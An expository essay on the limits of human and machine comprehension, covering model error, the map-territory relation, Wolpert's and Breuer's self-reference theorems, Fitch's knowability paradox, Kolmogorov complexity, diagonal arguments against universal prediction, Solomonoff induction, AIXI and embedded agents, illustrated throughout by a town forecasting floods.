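# The limits of human comprehension of reality, and how to act on incomplete models

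## Models, the world and the ways they can differ

The limits of human comprehension are limits on how much of reality a finite mind can represent, predict, explain or grasp. People therefore plan with models, which are simplified representations of parts of the world used to explain, predict or choose. A family deciding whether to leave a flooding valley relies on a model, as does a central bank setting an interest rate or a robot choosing its next movement. *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the part of the world that a model represents its target system. The target of the Bohr model is the atom, and the target of a wooden model ship in a towing tank is a full-sized ship.

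### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that would have no use for simplification. It would know every basic component of nature, the forces between them and the exact state of everything at one moment, and it would compute all the rest, past and future. Philosophers now call it Laplace's demon. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, split its ability into three powers:

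- computational omniscience: the demon can calculate the state of a system at any later time, from any starting state, arbitrarily fast;
- dynamical omniscience: it knows the true law by which one state leads to the next;
- observational omniscience: it knows the true starting state exactly.

Laplace added that the human mind "will always remain infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. A finite agent has none of the three powers. A weather office has to finish tonight's forecast before tomorrow, so it runs coarser equations than its scientists could write down. Those equations are approximations to begin with, and the office's instruments sample the air at scattered points and with some error. Frigg and colleagues observe that scholars have written at length about the missing computation and observations, but relatively little about what happens when the laws in the model are slightly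 off.

Laplace's picture also leaves out where the demon is. Human forecasters are embedded agents, part of the world they model and act on. The American philosopher Josiah Royce showed why this matters in an 1899 passage about a map, which the Mapping as Process essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* reprints. Royce imagines surveyors who level a patch of English ground and draw on it a perfect map of England, one that shows every detail of the country. The map is now one of those details, so it must contain a picture of itself, that picture must contain another, and so on without end. If the series stopped, the last map would lack something that England contains, and the surveyors' map would not be perfect.

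The perfect map's endless series of maps within maps converges mathematically to a single point, and Royce did not conclude that such a map is a contradiction. But he granted that nobody could physically build it. A map with finitely many marks cannot meet his standard, and neither can a finite agent's point-by-point model of a world that includes the agent.

### Maps that leave things out

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War, borrowed Royce's map in the 1930s and gave the subject its best-known slogan, "a map is not the territory". His own example used Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. A map that puts Paris between Dresden and Warsaw sends travellers the wrong way, which could be disastrous in a war or a medical emergency. A correct map keeps the cities in their real order, and Korzybski held that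 maps are useful because of this similarity of structure.

People who quote the slogan usually drop the part about structure. The essay in Mapping as Process traces this omission to the populariser S. I. Hayakawa, whose 1939 version leaves it out. The essay also criticises Korzybski for naively treating all maps as scaled-down copies of the ground for people to travel by. That is a fair complaint from a map scholar, but it does not affect the point about structure, and without that point the slogan gives no way to tell a good map from a bad one.

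A map is useful partly because it leaves things out. In his one-paragraph story *On Exactitude in Science*, Borges imagined an empire whose cartographers made more and more complete maps, until they had one the size of the empire that matched it point for point. Later generations found it useless and abandoned it to the weather. A traveller would have to search such a map as laboriously as the ground itself. Similarly, a mind with unlimited storage would still need some way to find what is relevant to the question at hand.

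People usually credit the British statistician George Box with the remark that all models are wrong. He and Norman Draper repeated it in a 1987 textbook and added that the practical question is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful" (quoted in Today in Science History). The answer depends a good deal on how a model differs from the world, and at least five kinds of difference need separate names.

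### Five gaps in a flood forecast

Suppose a town wants a day's warning of high water. Its engineer uses one rule: for every 10 millimetres of rain on the hills today, the river at the bridge will rise 20 centimetres tomorrow.

The rule leaves out many things, such as the colour of the water, the fish in it and the traffic on the bridge. Philosophers of science call this abstraction. On the usual view, an incomplete model can still be true, because a rule that leaves out fish does not deny that there are fish. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) quotes the philosopher Martin Jones, who described abstraction as "a matter of complete silence" about the features left out.

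By contrast, the engineer idealises deliberately when she treats the rain as if it fell evenly over the hills. She knows it does not, but the assumption keeps the sums easy. Physicists assume frictionless planes, and economists all-knowing consumers, for the same reason. Levy (2018), in *Idealization and abstraction*, describes idealisation as a deliberate mismatch between a description and the world. An idealised model is false even if it works well. Sometimes modellers can remove the false assumption in steps. For example, the engineer could divide the hills into ten districts and put a rain gauge in each. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have argued that some idealisations cannot be removed this way without dismantling the whole model.

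Omission and idealisation are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Rice objects that leaving out one feature almost always distorts others. For example, a biologist who leaves out the environment misdescribes what the genes contribute to development. The town's rule has the same problem because it leaves out how wet the soil already is, and so gives the same answer for a dry August and a wet February.

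Sánchez-Dorado finds the two mixed together in the maps of the Atlantic floor that the geologist Marie Tharp drew in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water, so she had to invent shadows, as if the sun shone on the undersea mountains. She also stretched heights forty times relative to distances to make the mid-ocean ridge visible, and used educated guesses to fill in areas that no ship had sounded. Her maps later helped geologists to accept plate tectonics.

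As these cases show, it is hard to sort whole models into the incomplete and the false. The distinction still works for the claims that people make with a model. The engineer's claim that "on dry ground, 10 millimetres of rain raises the river 20 centimetres" leaves out a lot but may be true. If she drops "on dry ground", the claim is false.

If the river does rise in proportion to the rain, but by 30 centimetres for every 10 millimetres, the rule has the right form but the wrong parameter value. This is the easiest kind of error to fix, because the engineer could work out the right value from the records of a few wet weeks.

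Structural model error is a difference between a model's equations and the target system's behaviour that no choice of numbers in the equations can remove. Suppose the river rises 20 centimetres per 10 millimetres of rain up to 40 millimetres, and 50 centimetres per 10 millimetres beyond that, because the soil can hold no more. It then rises 80 centimetres on a day with 40 millimetres of rain and 1.8 metres on a day with 60 millimetres. The engineer's rule assumes the same rise for every 10 millimetres, so no single number fits both days. Her original 20 centimetres is right for the 40-millimetre day but gives only 1.2 metres for the 60-millimetre day. Raising it to 30 centimetres corrects the forecast for the 60-millimetre day but gives 1.2 metres for the 40-millimetre day, which is 50% too high.

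Frigg and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a parameter in equations of the right form from error in the form itself, which leaves no correct parameter value to find. They use a simulated population of fish in a pond to argue that even a slight structural error can ruin a nonlinear model's probability forecasts.

Idealisation and structural error overlap. An idealisation is a falsehood put into a model on purpose, while a structural error is a fault in the model's equations, whether or not anybody knows about it. If an engineer uses a straight line to represent a curved relationship, her model has a structural error. The straight line is also an idealisation if she chose it for convenience, but not if she believes the relationship is straight.

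The last gap is made up of possibilities nobody has considered. An old dam in the hills could burst on a day without rain, but the rule has no variable for dams, and nobody in the town has ever thought of one failing. Economists call this condition unawareness. An unaware engineer has no probability to weigh against the cost of an inspection, as she would if she had judged a dam failure to be a one-in-a-thousand event.

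### What it means to comprehend

A town that closed all five gaps might still not comprehend its river in every sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept", and arguments about the limits of human comprehension often shift from one sense to another. Four senses are worth distinguishing.

A model represents a system when its parts stand for parts of the system, so that people can study the model to learn about the system. Even then, it takes work to apply the results to the system. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 scale model of a ship cannot find the ship's resistance by multiplying the model's by 100, because the two are related in a complicated, nonlinear way that has to be studied separately.

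People can predict what will happen without knowing why it happens. A flexible computer program with decades of river records might forecast floods well without explaining what causes them. Frigg and Hartmann warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that easily available computing power makes it tempting for scientists to build models with too many adjustable parameters, which may fit the data better without improving understanding of the mechanism.

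According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. An explanation of a flood, for example, might show that it would have peaked half a metre lower if the hills had kept their forest. A model can also explain something without predicting it well. Toy models, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and their prey, usually predict badly, but scientists keep them because they isolate a few causes. Philosophers disagree about how a false model can explain anything. Michael Strevens holds that the falsehoods in a good explanatory model concern only factors that make no difference to the outcome. Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks that they help people understand because they are false.

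In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that to understand something, a person must grasp a correct explanation of it as well as possess one. He takes grasping a property to be, roughly, an ability to recognise instances of it. A clerk who can recite that saturated soil sheds rain, but could not tell a saturated field from a dry one, possesses the explanation but does not grasp it.

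A limit on people's ability to predict, explain or understand the world does not necessarily limit the other two abilities. The three powers of Laplace's demon are all powers of prediction, so a proof that nobody could have them would not settle how much people can explain. A person can also receive a correct forecast, or even a correct explanation, that she cannot understand.

### Probabilities and choices

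People who know that their models fall short usually express their uncertainty in probabilities. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives rival hypotheses before seeing some data, and a posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood (the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true) and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a town thinks its river floods either one year in ten or one year in fifty, and gives each hypothesis a prior of 50%. A flood in the first year has a probability of 10% under the first hypothesis and 2% under the second, so it is five times as likely under the first, whose posterior is therefore five sixths, or about 83%.

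In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a flood would cost the town £500,000, a barrier that stops every flood costs £35,000 a year to rent, and utility is measured in pounds. Under the prior, the chance of a flood in a given year is 6% and the expected loss is £30,000, so the barrier is not worth its rent. Under the posterior, the chance is about 8.7% and the expected loss is about £43,000, so the town should rent the barrier.

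Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a true distribution *p* and a model's distribution *q*, it is the sum over all outcomes of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), and it is zero when the two are equal. Frigg and colleagues use it to compare the forecasts of a slightly wrong model with those of the true one. Suppose the river actually floods one year in five. The relative entropy is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04, for the one-in-ten hypothesis. For the one-in-fifty hypothesis, which is much further off, it is about 0.30.

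In that case the town's model is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses it considers is the true one. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not cure misspecification. Relative entropy is infinite when a model gives probability zero to something that can happen, because *q* is then zero where *p* is not. By this measure, a forecast that allows no chance of a dam bursting, where one can burst, is infinitely far from the truth, however well it predicts rain.

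## Why no predictor inside the world can predict all of it

Laplace's demon observes the world from outside. A predictor inside the world can be asked a question that it cannot answer correctly. Suppose a forecaster must reply yes or no to the question, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she says yes, she is wrong because she has not answered no. If she says no, she is wrong because she has answered no.

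In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) turns this riddle into a theorem about every physical thing that observes, predicts or remembers. He calls such a thing an inference device.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history covers all of time and obeys the laws of physics, whatever they are. Every history includes the device itself and the scientist who reads its screen, so how she sets it up and what it answers both depend on which history is the real one. Wolpert describes a device with two functions:

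- The setup function *X* gives the state in which the scientist starts the device, including its program, its data and the question.
- The conclusion function *Y* gives the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be any fact that varies between histories, such as the height of a river tomorrow. A device weakly infers Γ if, for every value Γ can take, there is some setup of the device that correctly answers "Does Γ have this value?" in every history containing that setup. This test is easy to pass, because a device needs only one such setup per question and its answers can be right by accident.

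Even so, every device fails the test for some yes/no question. For any device, let Γ be −*Y*, the opposite of its own answer. Asking whether Γ equals 1 then means asking, "Will the device answer no?" The correct reply is always the opposite of the device's answer, or −*Y*. To infer Γ, the device would need a setup under which *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible because *Y* is either 1 or −1.

A universe of four histories shows the theorem at work:

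| History | Question put to the device (*X*) | Device's answer (*Y*) | What the river does | Correct reply to "Will the device answer no?" (−*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will the river flood? | Yes | Floods | No |
| b | Will the river flood? | No | Stays in its banks | Yes |
| c | Will the river stay in its banks? | Yes | Stays in its banks | No |
| d | Will the river stay in its banks? | No | Floods | Yes |

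This device forecasts floods perfectly, both in histories a and b, where the engineer asks about a flood, and in c and d, where she asks the opposite question. It therefore weakly infers whether the river floods. But the third and fifth columns disagree in every row, so the device never correctly answers the question about itself. Adding more histories or setups would only add rows with the same disagreement.

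A computer can be unable to predict the future correctly even when the question does not mention the computer. Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and that a computer displays its answer at eleven o'clock. Each state the universe could be in at eleven with "yes" on the screen leads to one state at noon, and Wolpert calls the set of these noon states *H*. The question "Will the universe be outside *H* at noon?" is about the positions and speeds of particles and does not mention a computer. Yet the correct answer is yes exactly when the screen shows no. Wolpert points out that the computer would fail even if its program contained the correct answer.

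The proof assumes only that the device's answer is one of two possible facts about a history. It makes no assumption about the laws of physics, so it holds even in a finite clockwork universe with no chaos or quantum randomness. It also assumes no limit on computing power, so it covers machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. The same limit applies to a device that answers after the event, so nobody can build an infallible all-purpose recorder or measuring instrument.

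Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that Laplace could not rescue his demon by building a second demon for the question that defeats the first, then a third, and an overseer to choose between them. The whole team is also a device, so it gives one final answer and cannot infer the opposite of that answer.

### What other devices can know

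Under the theorem, every device misses some fact, so there can be no universal predictor. But this doesn't put any particular fact out of reach of all devices. Wolpert also proves that for any single function, there is a device that infers it, provided that there are more than two histories.

This second result is weaker than it seems, because the device in the proof does not forecast in the ordinary sense. To answer "Will the river flood?", its user picks a setup that occurs only in a history without a flood, and the device outputs "no". To answer "Will the river stay in its banks?", she picks a setup that occurs only in a history with a flood, and the device again outputs "no". The result shows that a flood forecaster is logically possible, but hydrologists and engineers would have to determine whether anyone can build a useful one.

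A second device can infer what the first one cannot. For example, a bystander who reads the forecaster's screen knows whether it says no. But two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Alice has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Bob say yes?", and Bob has one that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Alice say no?" Because the setups are compatible, both can occur together. Alice's answer would then have to be both the same as Bob's and the opposite of it, which is impossible.

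Wolpert also defines strong inference, which resembles one computer emulating another. A device strongly infers a second device if it can force the second into any setup and, at the same time, correctly answer either question about what the second will conclude. No two devices can strongly infer each other. If two devices, Alice and Bob, could, Bob would have a setup that guarantees he contradicts Alice. Alice could force him into that setup while guaranteeing that she agrees with him, so they would have to both agree and disagree.

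There can therefore be at most one universal device, and there may be none. Wolpert defines a universal device as one that strongly infers all the other devices and weakly infers all the facts under consideration. His abstract states the result as a limit of one "strong inference device" per universe, but the limit applies only to universal devices. Several devices can strongly infer others as long as they form a chain with no loops. A machine could be universal only for a moment, because the same machine an hour later counts as a different device.

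These results concern guaranteed predictions, and some of them weaken a great deal when probabilities are considered. In a 2017 paper, Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. He constructs two devices that infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1 by making the histories in which their setups conflict very rare. However, if the setups are statistically independent and each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies is at most a quarter. For example, both devices could score a half by answering one question about the other perfectly and guessing at the second.

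Using probabilities does not weaken the first theorem in this way. On the same scale, every device scores exactly 0 when predicting the opposite of its own answer, because it is always right about one of the two questions and always wrong about the other.

### Machines that defy forecasts

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If the box is told it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A few lines of code could control it. A predictor that has to reveal its forecast to the box will be wrong, however much it knows. Karl Popper made a version of this argument in 1950 to show that classical physics has limits on prediction too, and Donald MacKay used another in 1960 to study the logic of self-prediction.

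*Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, discusses Josef Rukavicka's one-page version of the argument. In it, a machine predicts that you will watch television this evening, so you listen to the radio instead. The post objects that you may not be free to choose, and that the machine might need more than a day to predict the next day. Neither objection applies to Ismael's box, which has no free will and can wait as long as necessary for the forecast.

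Several readers of the post made the better objection that the argument rules out only infallible public announcements, so a predictor could still be right every time if it kept its forecasts secret. Wolpert's theorem covers secret forecasts as well, because the predictor's answer only has to exist for there to be a fact that the predictor gets wrong. But that fact is about the predictor's own answer, so a silent predictor may still correctly predict which light will flash.

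The box also seems to cause trouble for determinism. If the past fixes the future, a predictor that knew the whole past could apparently work out the colour, tell the box and be right. Ismael begins her reply by noting that in Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if it is complete, because a body missing from the list could change the forces. A predictor inside the world could go on collecting facts forever without learning that its list was complete.

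Under relativity, what a box does an hour from now can depend on anything now within one light-hour of it, about a billion kilometres. News from a place ten light-minutes away takes ten minutes to arrive, so a predictor beside the box cannot yet know what is happening there. The last of the relevant information reaches the box only as the event happens. Ismael concludes that the state of the whole universe can fix the future even though no set of events in a predictor's own past does.

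The second part of Ismael's reply is that the forecast itself is one of the causes of the flash. To get the colour right, the predictor has to predict its own forecast, but each time it does so, it has to change the forecast. This is the main obstacle. Even if the predictor shielded the box from distant influences and became almost certain how it would respond to any given input, the box would still flash a different colour from the one announced.

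### Measuring a system from inside

In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved a related result, that an observer who is part of a system cannot distinguish all of the system's present states. For example, a world might consist only of a river and a gauge whose pointer reads "high" or "low". In one possible state of this world, the pointer is at "high" while the river is low. The gauge cannot indicate that state, because a reading of "high" means that the river is high.

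The general proof assumes that the world contains more than the apparatus, so that two different states of the world, *s* and *t*, can leave the apparatus in the same state. To measure *s* exactly, the apparatus needs a reading that means *s* and nothing else. That reading must also be the one the apparatus has when the world is in state *s*, or the measurement would misdescribe the apparatus itself. The same is true of *t*, but the apparatus has the same reading in both states. That reading would have to mean only *s* and also only *t*, which is impossible, so the apparatus cannot measure both states exactly.

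Breuer's proof applies to classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. His proof and Wolpert's both rely on the observer being part of what it observes, but Breuer's observer fails to identify a complete state, whereas Wolpert's device fails on one yes/no question. An observer outside the system could tell Breuer's two states apart, but no such observer exists if the system is the whole universe.

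### Truths that nobody can know

Another argument, which does not depend on physics or devices, shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 and credited it to an anonymous referee, whom scholars later identified as Alonzo Church.

Suppose an even number of raindrops fell on a bridge yesterday, and nobody ever finds this out. Then the sentence "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. Anyone who knew this would have to know that the number was even, which would make the second half of the sentence false. Nobody can know something false, so nobody can know that the sentence is true, even though it is.

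The general proof takes the same steps. Write K*p* for "somebody, at some time, knows that *p*".

1. Assume that every truth can be known.
2. Suppose that some truth *p* is never known, so that "*p* and not K*p*" is true.
3. By step 1, somebody could know "*p* and not K*p*".
4. Anyone who knew it would know both parts. Knowing the first part makes K*p* true.
5. People can only know what is true, so knowing the second part makes K*p* false.
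6. This is a contradiction, so step 2 must be wrong if step 1 is right. Every truth is known by somebody at some time.

Hardly anyone believes that conclusion, and many philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, accept that some truths are unknowable. The argument is a serious problem for those who tie truth to what people could in principle verify.

They could avoid this by changing the logic. Intuitionistic logic does not allow "not not *p*" to be replaced by "*p*". Williamson pointed out in 1982 that an intuitionist can therefore derive only that no truth stays unknown, and need not accept that somebody knows each one. This may not help much, because the intuitionist still cannot say that there is a truth about the raindrops that nobody will ever know.

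Neil Tennant instead restricts the claim to truths that a person could know without contradiction. This blocks the proof, but critics complain that it simply exempts the counterexamples. Dorothy Edgington suggests that people in another possible situation could know that, in ours, the number was even and nobody knew. But it is hard to explain how those people could single out our situation from all the other possible ones.

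The result is a narrow limit on comprehension. Somebody could have counted the raindrops. The argument shows only that nobody could have known the combined fact. This is true in any world where people fail to find something out.

### How much this matters in practice

Being unable to answer Wolpert's trick question doesn't hinder a hydrologist, and Wolpert himself says the limits are often irrelevant because people care about particular facts. Ismael adds that a forecaster's predictions have so little effect on the tides in New Zealand or on the cosmos that she can all but ignore it.

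People react to forecasts, and their reactions can change the outcome. Election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and a forecast of deaths in a flood may prove wrong because the town evacuates. Traders also act on one another's predictions, so the stock market is a poor example in Jeroen Mostert's comment on *Laplace's Demon* that few would complain about a demon that could predict the market but not paradoxes.

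Usually a forecaster can allow for such reactions. Suppose turnout in an election will be 80% minus a quarter of whatever figure a pollster publishes, because people stay at home if they expect long queues. If she publishes 80%, turnout will be 60%. If she publishes 64%, turnout will be 64%. When turnout responds smoothly to the forecast, there is always at least one figure that will come true if published. Wolpert criticises an earlier informal argument for claiming that a forecast of a person's future cannot allow for the effect of her learning it, on the grounds that control engineers routinely allow for such effects. Ismael's box is different because it has only two responses and neither announcement comes true.

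A prediction can also help make itself true. Ismael regards a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. A woman who decides to go for a walk in the afternoon does not need to predict her decision from the state of her brain, and if she usually does what she decides, she also knows that she will probably go.

The self-referential limits therefore matter most when people or machines have a reason to defy a forecast, as an opponent in a game does. A flood forecaster is much more likely to run out of data, memory or computing time than to reach those limits.

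## What limited memory and computation rule out

A flood forecaster who never faces a trick question still has to store her model and run it in time. Suppose a valley has 300 fields, each either saturated or not, and she wants a table that gives tomorrow's forecast (flood or no flood) for every combination. Each forecast takes one bit (a single yes or no), and each field doubles the number of combinations, so the table needs 2³⁰⁰ bits, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

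In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. He imagined the matter turned into radiation, the form with the most possible arrangements, and calculated how many bits it would take to distinguish them. His figure is rough, but a few more fields would outweigh even a large error, since adding twenty makes the table a million times bigger. If gravity can store information too, the total may reach 10¹²⁰ bits, though Lloyd warns that an accurate figure must wait for a quantum theory of gravity. A table for 420 fields would be far too big even for that much storage.

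Lloyd also estimated how much computing the universe could have done. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2*E*/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon over the roughly 10¹⁰ years since the big bang and got about 10¹²⁰ operations. A quantum computer would need at least that many to simulate the universe's history accurately. Vastola (2020) concludes in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* that a Laplace's demon made of matter would need time to think, and that a prediction is worthless if making it takes longer than waiting for the event.

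### Worlds with short descriptions

The counting argument rules out the table, but the forecaster may not need one. If the river floods whenever more than 200 fields are saturated, one line of code can replace the table.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter lets one language run any program written in another. A million zeros have very low complexity, and so do the first million digits of pi, although they look random. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

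Most strings, like the coin flips, can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than those strings. Each program prints only one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. The same is true of flood tables. Regular worlds are rare among the possible ones, and the forecaster has to hope that she lives in one.

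There is good evidence that the world is regular enough to compress. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about embedded agents, points out that photographs and sound recordings are not like white noise and that people compress files every day. Vastola traces much of this regularity to physics. Distant experiments do not affect each other's outcomes, so scientists can study one system without tracking all the others. The behaviour of rocks also hardly depends on the details of what quarks do.

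Locality alone saves an enormous amount of memory. Suppose each field's state tomorrow depends only on today's states of that field and its uphill and downhill neighbours. Three fields have eight possible combinations of states, so each field needs an 8-bit table, and the valley's 300 fields need 2,400 bits. Without locality, a single table listing the whole valley's next state for every present state would need about 6 × 10⁹² bits. If every field also follows the same rule, one 8-bit table is enough for the whole valley.

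### Short rules without short cuts

A world with a short description can still be hard to predict. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, takes place on an endless grid of black and white squares. At each step, a black square stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white square turns black if exactly three are. The game has no other rules, yet patterns in it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

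Some questions about Life are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly for every starting pattern. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When the second program is given its own text, the checker's prediction about it is therefore wrong. Since patterns in Life can imitate any program, no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether a particular square will ever turn black.

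The question is hard because it asks whether the square is ever black, which sets no limit on the number of steps. Anyone can find out whether the square is black at step 1,000 by running 1,000 steps. The valley of 300 fields has a finite number of states, so if its rule is fixed, it must start repeating within about 2 × 10⁹⁰ days. Every question about its future therefore has a computable answer, though people may not have time to compute it.

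Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its distant future with much less work than running it step by step. A clock is reducible, because division shows that an hour hand at twelve now will be at four in a million hours. Parts of an irreducible process can also be reducible. In Life, a five-square pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after four billion steps it will have moved a billion squares, unless something gets in its way. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* calls such regularities "pockets of reducibility" and suggests that concepts correspond to them.

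It is not clear how much of nature is irreducible. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take a minimum amount of work, but nobody has proved this about rivers or economies, and failing to find a shortcut does not show that none exists.

Irreducibility limits exact prediction much more than approximate prediction. The exact record of a billion coin flips takes about a billion bits, but a forecaster can be more than 99.8% sure, without calculating each flip, that the number of heads will be within 50,000 of half a billion. Physicists use the same kind of averaging to describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of by the paths of its molecules.

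Some questions have no useful approximate answer. Whether a series of fair coin flips contains an even number of heads depends on every flip, so someone who has seen all but one still has only a 50% chance of guessing right.

### Sequences that defeat a predictor

Even with unlimited time and memory, no program could learn every pattern that programs can produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to reduce scientific inference to formal rules of probability. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives a short proof of the same kind, called a diagonal argument.

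For any program that reads a string of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every digit wrong. A second program can generate that sequence by running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction.

For example, suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit of the sequence is the opposite of its prediction. Its first prediction is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Its next prediction is 1, so the second digit is 0. There is now a tie, so it predicts 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence is 101010…, which is easy to continue. A programmer could teach the predictor to spot alternating digits, but the same construction would produce a different sequence that defeats the improved version. A predictor that guesses randomly still has a success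 rate of about 50% or below if each digit is the one it is less likely to choose.

Ismael's box must receive the forecast to flash the colour that the forecast rules out. Putnam's sequence does not react to anything, and someone could write it down before anyone builds the predictor.

Every computable sequence has a program that predicts it perfectly, because the predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence. But no single program can learn to predict them all. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

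He also proves that a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity must itself be complex. The sequence that defeats a predictor is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that, so the predictor must have a complexity of about a million bits or more.

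Legg constructs a predictor only slightly longer than this minimum. But to write it, a programmer would have to know how many programs of up to a million bits generate endless sequences, which no general method can calculate. He also shows that beyond some level of complexity, no fixed set of axioms can prove that any particular predictor is this powerful.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million coin flips and then continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will be right about every term after the flips. How much Legg's theorem matters to a real forecaster therefore depends on which sequences she has to predict.

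### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method that learns every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. The method, called Solomonoff induction, treats every program as a hypothesis about the source of the data. A program of *L* bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards a program as soon as its output disagrees with the data, and calculates the probability of the next digit from the weights of the remaining programs.

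Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. If a ten-bit program continues the alternation and a twenty-bit program switches to all ones, the ten-bit program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the twenty-bit one.

Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the method gives the correct next digit a probability of a half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence. Each time this happens, the total probability it has assigned to the data so far falls by at least half, and that total can never fall below that program's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

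Putnam's argument shows that no program can carry out Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff induction learns to predict every computable sequence and any program fails on at least one. The obstacle is that no general method can tell whether a program will ever print another digit, as Turing proved. A program that has printed ten correct digits and then nothing for an hour may be about to print the next one, or it may never print again.

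In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used Solomonoff's idea to define an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable either, so no program can simulate a world that includes AIXI's actions. Any world that contains AIXI is therefore missing from the environments it considers, and its model of that world is misspecified.

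*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the "grain of truth" problem. Ordinary embedded agents have it for a simpler reason: an agent "can't fit inside its own head".

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that treat themselves as part of the universe and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Their hypotheses must include worlds that contain agents like them, so the paper uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can consult the oracle about how likely another program is to give a certain output, even if the other program also consults it. If a program always does the opposite of the oracle's answer, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, which makes the program's output random too. Two of these agents can form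 consistent predictions of each other. But no computer can implement a reflective oracle, so the agents are still theoretical ideals.

Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* disagree about whether ideals such as Solomonoff induction help people build working predictors. One argues that searching all practical strategies for the best one is not itself practical. On this view, a program that forecasts well does not approximate Solomonoff induction, just as a strong chess player does not approximate consulting every possible chess player. Another replies that chess programs work well by searching to a limited depth and estimating the rest. The critic answers that there are many ways to cut an ideal method short, and the ideal does not explain why some work and others fail. This is a good objection to using the ideals as blueprints, but it does not affect the proofs about what no program can do.

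### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave the name "big world hypothesis" to the idea that the world is much bigger than the agents in it. An agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution to a problem. It should instead keep adjusting an approximate solution, a practice researchers call tracking.

Suppose a river gauge can store only one number, the river's rise for every 10 millimetres of rain, and the true figure is 20 centimetres in summer and 50 in winter. If the gauge always uses 35, it is wrong by 15 centimetres every time. If it replaces the number after each storm with the rise it has just measured, it is wrong by 30 centimetres at the first storm of each season and right for the rest. A gauge with a calendar and room for two numbers could store both figures and would no longer need to update them.

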